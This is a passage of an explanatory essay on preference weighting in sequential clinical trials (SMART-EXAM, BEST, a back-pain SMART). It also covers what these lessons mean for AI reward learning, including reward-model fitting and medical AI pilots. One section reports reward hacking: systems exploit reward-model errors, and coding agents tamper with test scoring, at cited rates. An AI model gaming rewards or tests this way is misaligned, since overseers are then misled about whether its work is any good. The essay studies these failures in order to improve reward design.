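Researchers know each patient's chance of getting each treatment, so they can correct for these chances when they estimate how well each policy works. In the second stage, a patient who wants B but gets A had a 20% chance of A, so their weight is 1/0.20 = 5, while a patient who gets A with a 77% chance has a weight of 1.3. When the chances vary this much, a few heavily weighted patients can strongly affect the estimate.

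Wang and colleagues ran 500 simulated trials for each setting. SMART-EXAM clearly improved patients' chances of getting what they wanted and their average outcomes. With equal numbers of places, it was usually somewhat worse than an ordinary SMART at finding a good policy for future patients, but a higher floor narrowed the gap. When the floor was 30% and the 200 patients tended to want the treatment that suited them less, it found the best policy in 81.2% of runs, compared with 82.4% for the ordinary design, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

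They also applied the design to data based on a trial for children with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. Preferences were not recorded in that trial, so they assumed that children who had not kept to their first treatment would be more likely to want a second treatment added than the first intensified. Again, a low floor gave participants the most benefit but made the best policy harder to identify.

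The market doesn't account for how strongly patients feel. A patient who slightly prefers A has the same budget as one who dreads B, so a place on A can go to someone who hardly cares. Predicted gains also don't affect the chances of patients who want the less popular treatment. In the example, a patient who would do much better with A but wants B still has an 80% chance of B. Some people would call that respect for the patient's wishes, but a patient who is mistaken about A would be helped more by better information than by better odds.

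Wang and colleagues acknowledge that patients who have said what they want may be more disappointed when they don't get it. They suggest explaining the odds carefully, or predicting preferences from earlier data instead of asking. But a wrong prediction would make patients less likely to get the treatment they want.

### The BEST trial

BEST, an American back-pain trial, randomises patients without regard to their answers to its preference questionnaires, which LUQ-Learning was designed to use. *Statistical Design and Rationale of the Biomarkers for Evaluating Spine Treatments (BEST)* (Sperger, Kidwell and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial's four treatments, none of them a placebo: a self-care programme, acceptance and commitment therapy (a talking treatment), the antidepressant duloxetine, and exercise with manual therapy.

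Patients spent 12 weeks on a randomly assigned first treatment. They then rated how much they had changed, from 1 to 7 with lower numbers better, and completed the trial's main scale of pain, enjoyment of life and activity, which runs from 0 (best) to 10. The answers determined the second 12 weeks:

| Rating of change | Main scale | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Below 4 | Continue the first treatment |
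| 1–2 | 4 or above | Continue and add a random second treatment |
| 3–4 | Any | Randomly add or switch, with a random new treatment |
| 5–7 | Any | Switch to a random new treatment |

Patients who started with self-care could only add to it, because they could not unlearn what they had been taught. The trial also accepted people who could not have one of the four treatments. This resembles the refusals allowed in STAR*D, but Sperger and colleagues discuss it mainly in terms of medical reasons to avoid a treatment.

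The trial aimed for 630 patients to complete both stages. In simulations with that many, the trial had an 81% chance of finding a policy that achieved at least 90% of the best possible average improvement. Recruitment went better than planned. *Baseline characteristics of participants in the Biomarkers for Evaluating Spine Treatments* (2025) reports that 1,019 people enrolled and the trial randomised 805 of them. The study ran from 2022 to 2024, according to UNC CSCC's *Biomarkers for Evaluating Spine Treatment*, a page from the trial's coordinating centre. Outcome results do not seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

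When they do, the main analysis will use Q-learning to find the policy with the greatest average improvement on the main scale. It won't weigh the three parts of that scale by each patient's preferences. A later analysis could do so, comparing patients whose random treatments happened to match a preference-guided policy against those whose treatments didn't. But only about 200 of the 805 would match on the first treatment, and about a third of those who then needed a new one would match again. With so few patients, the analysis could miss even a worthwhile benefit, let alone one as small as the benefit in the LUQ-Learning simulations.

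### When the treatments hardly differ

Another back-pain SMART has already reported its results. Julie Fritz and colleagues randomised 374 adults to physical therapy and 375 to cognitive behavioural therapy for eight weeks (HealthDay, 2026). Patients whose disability had not improved by at least 50% after ten weeks counted as non-responders, according to NEJM Clinician. The researchers randomised 423 of them again, either to mindfulness or to the treatment they had not yet had.

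After ten weeks, physical therapy was ahead by 2.8 points on a 100-point disability scale, less than half of the 6 points that count as the smallest important difference. Pain did not differ significantly. After 52 weeks, neither second-stage strategy was ahead on disability or pain. ReachMD's *SMART Study Compares Staged Nonpharmacologic Care for Chronic Low Back Pain* (2026) gives estimated differences of 0.43 points out of 100 for disability and 0.05 out of 10 for pain.

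On a common ten-point scale, the two strategies differ by about 0.05 points or less on each outcome. A weighted average of the two differences can't exceed the larger one, so on these estimates no preference weight could put either strategy ahead by more than about 0.05 points. When any two treatments hardly differ on either outcome, measuring the weight precisely would waste the patient's time.

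Averages can hide subgroups of patients who respond very differently, and the choice of treatment would matter for them. Fritz and colleagues could not detect any such subgroups. Fewer patients than expected started their assigned treatment, especially when it was cognitive behavioural therapy, and this may have made the treatments look more alike than they are. The trial's news reports don't include how many of the patients who did not start had wanted a different treatment.

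The result also leaves out how patients experience the treatments. Some would enjoy mindfulness and hate another round of exercises. If both treatments lead to the same pain and disability, these preferences are the best reason to choose one over the other, and a doctor can learn them by asking which treatment the patient would rather have.

Researchers who want to test preference weights should therefore compare treatments that each do better on a different outcome patients care about, as olanzapine and ziprasidone do in the CATIE schizophrenia data. A trial of those two drugs would be much more likely to show whether preference weights help than a trial of second-stage treatments for back pain.

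## What carries over to reward learning for autonomous decisions

If a questionnaire gets a patient's preference weight wrong, the doctor may notice that the recommended treatment doesn't suit the patient and choose another. A system that acts without approval has no such check when it decides, so errors in its objective matter more. Designers of these systems could learn from medicine's long experience of measuring values, but the rewards the systems learn differ from health utilities in important ways.

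### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

Developers often train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers to the same request, a reward model learns to give the preferred answers higher scores, and the chatbot then learns to produce answers that score highly. The usual formula is the one behind many discrete choice experiments, which machine-learning researchers call the Bradley–Terry model:

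probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores. They are fitted by minimizing the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to each choice people actually made. Suppose 8 of 10 people prefer A to B. The average is lowest, at 0.50, when A's score leads by ln(8/2), or 1.39. It rises to 0.69 if the two scores are equal and to 0.65 if A leads by 3.

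If 6 of 10 people also prefer B to C, B's lead over C is ln(6/4), or 0.41. A's lead over C is then 1.79, and the model predicts that 86% of people would prefer A to C, although nobody has compared the two. In a real system a neural network calculates the scores from the text, so it can also score answers that no one has seen. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the assumptions behind the formula, including that a single number captures what people want and that it doesn't matter who is judging. These assumptions often fail in practice.

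A health utility has fixed anchors at death and full health, so 0.6 is supposed to mean the same for arthritis as for blindness. Reward scores have no anchors, and *ResponseRank* (2025) points out that they are comparable only between items connected by similar comparisons. If people compare poems only with poems and computer programs only with programs, a poem that scores 3 isn't necessarily worth more than a program that scores 2.

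The evidence that a reward model works is also different. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends testing whether the model predicts comparisons held back from training, whether its probabilities are accurate, and how a system trained on it behaves. The first test is the easiest, but it is like asking patients the same kind of question twice, which can't show that their answers are right.

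### Raters who want different things

A reward model usually combines the preferences of many people. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) notes that the standard method treats their differences as noise around one true preference. If 60% of people choose answer A over answer B, the model therefore scores A 0.41 higher, whether everyone is nearly indifferent or 60% strongly want A and 40% strongly want B. Either answer will do in the first case, but in the second, giving everyone A fails the 40% who strongly want B.

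Strong disagreement among raters seems to be common. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) found that, in two datasets where several people had rated the same answers, the ratings often formed separate clusters instead of scattering around an average. *PEBS* (2026) adds that raters use scales differently, and that a pooled model fits an average rater who may not match any real one. Such a model can be inaccurate for individual raters even when its overall accuracy is high. *PEBS* proposes estimating each rater's use of the scale separately, while pulling the estimates towards the group's average.

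*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) goes further and argues for learning a separate reward for each person. Its case is stronger when answers differ in several ways at once. Suppose 70% of users share the majority's view on length, 70% on formality and 70% on detail, and these preferences are independent. Then only about 34% of users agree with the majority on all three.

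Personal rewards need more answers from each person, though. Some disagreement also has nothing to do with values, and *Hidden Consensus* (2026) lists ambiguous wording as another cause. If two people prefer different responses because they read the question differently, the system should ask what the user meant.

### How optimisation finds the errors

Reward hacking is getting a high reward by exploiting flaws in how the reward is calculated instead of doing the intended task. It can happen even when the errors are random, and the more candidates a system searches, the more its choice reflects the reward model's errors. Suppose those errors have a standard deviation of 1 point and all the candidate answers are equally good. If the system picks the higher-scoring of two answers, the model has overrated that answer by about 0.6 points on average. If it picks the highest-scoring of 10,000,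 the average is about 3.9 points.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deliberately produced this failure in systems trained on scores from written marking criteria. After a certain point in training, the reward the system was maximising kept rising while a cleaner measure of quality levelled off or fell. The experiments included HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with marking criteria. Systems that exploited the reward did worse on their training task than systems trained on the clean reward.

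Agents that use tools can also cheat on programmed tests, for instance by tampering with the scoring. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports a benchmark in which DeepSeek-V3 used exploits in 0.6% of cases and a sibling model trained with reinforcement learning did so in 13.9%. Both models are nearly two years old, and the comparison covers only one model family. *EvilGenie* (2025) found hacking in all three coding agents it tested. It also found that hacking declined over time among Anthropic's reasoning models, but couldn't rule out that the hacking had merely moved to harder tasks. *EvalSafetyGap* warns against combining such rates, because exploiting a learned reward and tampering with a test are different failures.

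### Hand-written rewards for treating patients

Researchers who train treatment policies for intensive care often write the reward by hand. In 2018 Komorowski and colleagues published a sepsis treatment system with a reward of +100 if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died, with nothing in between. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *MEDR*, criticise such rewards. A robust patient may survive poor treatment and a very ill one may die despite good treatment, so the reward can credit the wrong decisions. It also ignores the quality of recovery and the harm done by aggressive treatment.

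In their alternative, medR, a language model writes the reward function as a program. In simplified form, it is

reward = rise in health score − λ × intensity of treatment

The health score is higher when measurements such as blood pressure are recent and close to normal, and it counts for less as time passes. Keeping a patient stable without improvement therefore earns no reward. The number λ sets how much improvement justifies more treatment, so it acts as a preference weight. But λ is the same for a patient who would accept anything to survive and one who dreads another week on a ventilator.

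Xu and colleagues report scores 77.3%, 66.7% and 60.3% above those of clinicians for sepsis, mechanical ventilation and dialysis. They calculated these scores from past patients' records, using a reward that another language model had written, so the percentages are not improvements in survival. The percentages also depend on where the reward's zero point is. For sepsis, the score rose from −54.50 to −12.37, but if every score were 100 points lower, the same rise would be a 27% improvement. For dialysis, medR scored −34.73 and the survival-only reward −34.95, which is no real difference.

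Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, studied a related problem with simulated patients. A small medical language model could ask about symptoms and test results before choosing an action. Its reward was the value of the action for that patient minus 0.03 for each question. One version learned from this final reward alone, while another got extra credit in training for questions that reduced uncertainty about how ill the patient was. Murphy and Saenz then scored both on the original reward:

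| Training for diagnosis | Average value | Value in emergencies | Questions per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.251 | 0.160 | 2.5 |
| Final reward only | 0.285 | 0.098 | 1.8 |
| Final reward plus credit for questions | 0.313 | 0.157 | 2.1 |

Training on the final reward alone raised average performance but made performance in emergencies worse. The system learned to ask fewer questions, which was an easy improvement, and stopped well short of the best policy. The reward itself did not favour haste, since the best possible policy under it asks 3.9 questions.

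The test set contained only two emergencies, so those figures are at most illustrative. The 35 moderately ill patients provide better evidence. With the final reward alone, at least one of 12 attempts came close to the best possible result for 38% of these patients, compared with 67% with credit for questions.

The right amount of credit depended on the task. When the system had to choose an anticoagulant dose, it asked 1.2 questions per patient with a low credit, 2.7 with a medium one and 4.1 with a high one, while the ideal was about 2.8. Murphy and Saenz set the values of the actions by hand, without having clinicians validate them, and the simulation left out patients' preferences.

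### Medical systems that act on their own

Some medical devices already act without a person approving each decision. Automated insulin pumps read a glucose sensor and adjust the dose every few minutes. The manufacturer designs the control rule, and many pumps let the patient or clinician choose a glucose target within limits. The patient can therefore influence the objective, but only through a quantity that is easy to measure.

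Prescription renewal is moving in the same direction. In January 2026, Doctronic started a pilot in Utah in which a chatbot handles renewals of about 190 common drugs. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* rules out new prescriptions, addictive drugs and changes to treatment plans. In the first phase, a licensed practitioner must authorise every renewal. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, practitioners were still authorising every renewal after seven months, and doctors would check 10% of cases in the next phase.

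Other pilots go beyond routine renewals. Utah has approved a system that writes first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Another pilot is planned for psychiatric patients whose condition is stable (Constantin, 2026, *Legion Health raises $17M to let AI renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah*). The US health research agency ARPA-H is funding work on an autonomous agent for heart disease that would treat patients directly and involve clinicians when needed.

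In Doctronic's early results, the system recommended renewal for 72 of every 100 requests and referred the other 28 to a doctor. Reviewing doctors considered about nine of the referrals overly cautious, and for about two of the renewals, neither of two reviewers thought approval was appropriate. The company says it can tune the system to approve more, but whether it should depends on a value judgement about how bad an unsuitable renewal is compared with a needless referral. For example, a change that avoided three needless referrals for each extra unsuitable renewal would be worthwhile only if an unsuitable renewal were less than three times as bad as a needless referral. The published figures measure agreement with doctors, so they don't show how patients would weigh the two errors.

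The company and the state set the limits of the pilot. In *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, Perrone (2026) reports that none of the five AI specialists on its oversight board was a doctor, and that 11 members of the state's medical licensing board asked for a halt. The system can only continue an existing plan, so it relies on the values that the patient and prescriber acted on earlier. The American College of Physicians (ACP) objects that the patient's treatment goals may have changed since then.

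### Anchor the scale to real stakes

An autonomous system often has to weigh a likely benefit against a small chance of harm. To do this, it needs to know how much worse the harm is, and comparisons provide little evidence of this. Suppose a good result scores 1, a cautious one 0 and a harmful one either −6 or −50. The Bradley–Terry formula predicts that about one person in 400 would prefer the harmful result to the cautious one if harm scores −6, and that practically nobody would if it scores −50. If the true score is −50 but raters click the wrong button once in 400 comparisons, the fitted score will be about −6.

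Suppose the system can choose between the cautious result and an action with a 95% chance of the good result and a 5% chance of harm. The action's expected score is 0.65 if harm scores −6, but −1.55 if harm scores −50. A reward model that ranks every pair of results correctly can therefore still lead the system to choose a reckless action.

Health economists would ask people what risk of harm they would accept for the benefit. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses a simpler anchor, in which raters also say whether each answer is above each of two fixed levels of quality. That fixes the scale, but it would help with decisions about risk only if the levels corresponded to real consequences.

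Questions about risk can be unreliable, and the DARTS II trial dropped the standard gamble because it confused patients. But the questions can describe the choice the system will face, as the probability trade-off does, and the answers don't need to be precise. The action is worth taking only if harm scores above −19, so an answer that is wrong by a factor of two still leads to the right decision in both cases.

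### Check one way of asking against another

Health economists found the errors in the standard gamble by measuring the same preferences with a second method. Testing a reward model on held-out comparisons can't expose such errors, because those comparisons share the biases of the ones used to train it. Raters also may not have a settled preference to measure. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some raters' answers express stable preferences, while others express weak preferences shaped by the task, or no preference.

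Using a second method takes more resources, and a disagreement doesn't show which method is wrong. The two may also share a bias. In the reward-hacking experiments with marking criteria, some of the damaged models' scores barely fell on Arena-Hard, a general test. The researchers suspect that the language model judging that test gave higher scores for the same tricks.

The check is therefore useful only if the second method is likely to make different mistakes from the first. Designers could compare people's immediate choices between answers with their opinions a week later, when they know whether the advice worked. If the two disagree, the system shouldn't optimize strongly for that part of the reward, even if the designers don't know which is right.

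### Ask where the answer could change the decision

As in the clinic, a question is useful only if some answer would change the decision. In the example with a 5% chance of harm, suppose the designers already know that harm scores between −30 and −60. More questions could narrow that range, but the system should choose caution for any score within it. If the range were −10 to −30, a single question about whether harm is worse than −19 could determine the choice.

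*Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) studies how to choose the next comparison to ask for. Many such methods aim to reduce uncertainty about the scores, which isn't quite the right target. Murphy and Saenz recognise the same weakness in how their own method credits questions, and suggest rewarding a question for how much it improves the expected decision.

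This is harder for a general-purpose assistant than for a doctor choosing between two drugs. Nobody can list the assistant's future decisions, and training changes which answers it considers. Designers can partly address this by fitting several reward models to the same data, finding requests for which the models rank different actions highest, and asking people about those. They should also keep asking about some requests chosen at random, because all the models may be confidently wrong about the same thing.

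### Judge a reward by the decisions it leads to

Accuracy alone is a poor guide to the behaviour a reward will produce, because training can lead a system to exploit the few cases in which a generally accurate reward is wrong. Conversely, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that, in a common form of reinforcement learning, some reward errors are harmless and some help. For example, underrating a mediocre answer may push a system towards a better one.

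Decisions have to be tested by a measure that is independent of the reward. Tan and colleagues compared their sepsis policies by patients' outcomes because policies trained on different rewards can't be ranked fairly by any one of those rewards. Their comparison shows only associations, but it is closer to what matters to patients than medR's score, which comes from another learned reward.

A trustworthy measure of good decisions is often too slow or expensive to use in training, which would apply it millions of times. A doctor can carefully review hundreds of renewals, but not every step of training. Keeping the measure out of training also keeps it trustworthy, because the system never learns to exploit it.

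Such audits can miss rare failures. Suppose one renewal in 1,000 is dangerous and doctors check a random 10%. After 10,000 renewals, about ten will have been dangerous, and there is a 37% chance that the doctors checked none of them. Auditors should therefore check more of the high-risk cases and report those results separately from the overall average.

### Check goals inferred from experts

The STEP-BD analysis showed that goals inferred from experts' decisions can be quite unreliable. A system can also pursue a wrongly inferred goal much further than any expert did, into situations where nobody's behaviour provides evidence about what is good.

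Experts know things they can't put into words, and a designer who ignored their decisions would lose that knowledge. Asking people directly also produces errors. Designers therefore have good reasons to use expert behaviour as a starting point, or as a limit on how far a system may depart from normal practice. They can do either without treating the inferred goal as correct.

Even perfect examples can mislead a model if they leave out rare cases. Murphy and Saenz trained a model on ideal diagnostic conversations after removing 70% of those about emergencies. It did well on average, with a value of 0.337, but scored −0.285 on the 14 emergencies in a test of 200 patients. Further reinforcement learning raised the emergency score to at most 0.092 and lowered the average. Collecting the missing examples is probably the best remedy. The independent check on an inferred goal, as on weights inferred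 from prescriptions, is whether it predicts what the people affected say they want.

### Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

Clinical methods work with a few outcomes named in advance, such as symptoms and side effects, so patients can use a questionnaire to rate how much each one matters. An AI assistant that writes software or manages someone's affairs can affect things that nobody thought to list, and no preference weight covers them. Trials also provide estimates of how likely each clinical outcome is. Without such estimates, a designer can't calculate whether an action is worth the risk, even if they know exactly how bad the harm would be.

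A patient can usually understand the decision and refuse the treatment, and bears most of the consequences, but an AI system may serve one person at the expense of others who never agreed to it. Measuring each person's values more accurately doesn't settle how to weigh one person's values against another's. Medicine faces this problem in budget decisions, where it relies on average public preferences and political authority, but the methods for individual patients don't address it. Those methods also mostly treat preferences as something to discover, while an AI system may be able to change them.

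The clinical methods also optimise over very few options. In the A/B example, an error in the preference weight can't leave the patient worse off by more than 0.3, because the only options are two treatments that doctors already consider acceptable. A system that can search through thousands of actions has no such limit, so an error that would be harmless in a clinic may lead it to an action no expert would consider acceptable. Measuring preferences better doesn't solve this. Restricting the system to a short list of approved actions would help, but would make it much less useful.

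AI researchers have an easier task in one respect, because a robot can repeat a task while a person watches two complete attempts and says which was better. A patient, as Zitovsky and colleagues note, goes through treatment only once. Tan and colleagues compare the courses of different patients, but this is only a partial substitute because it leads to one reward for everybody. The advantage of repetition shrinks when a system's effects last for years, because people can't compare two versions of a decade spent relying on an AI adviser as they can compare two of its answers.
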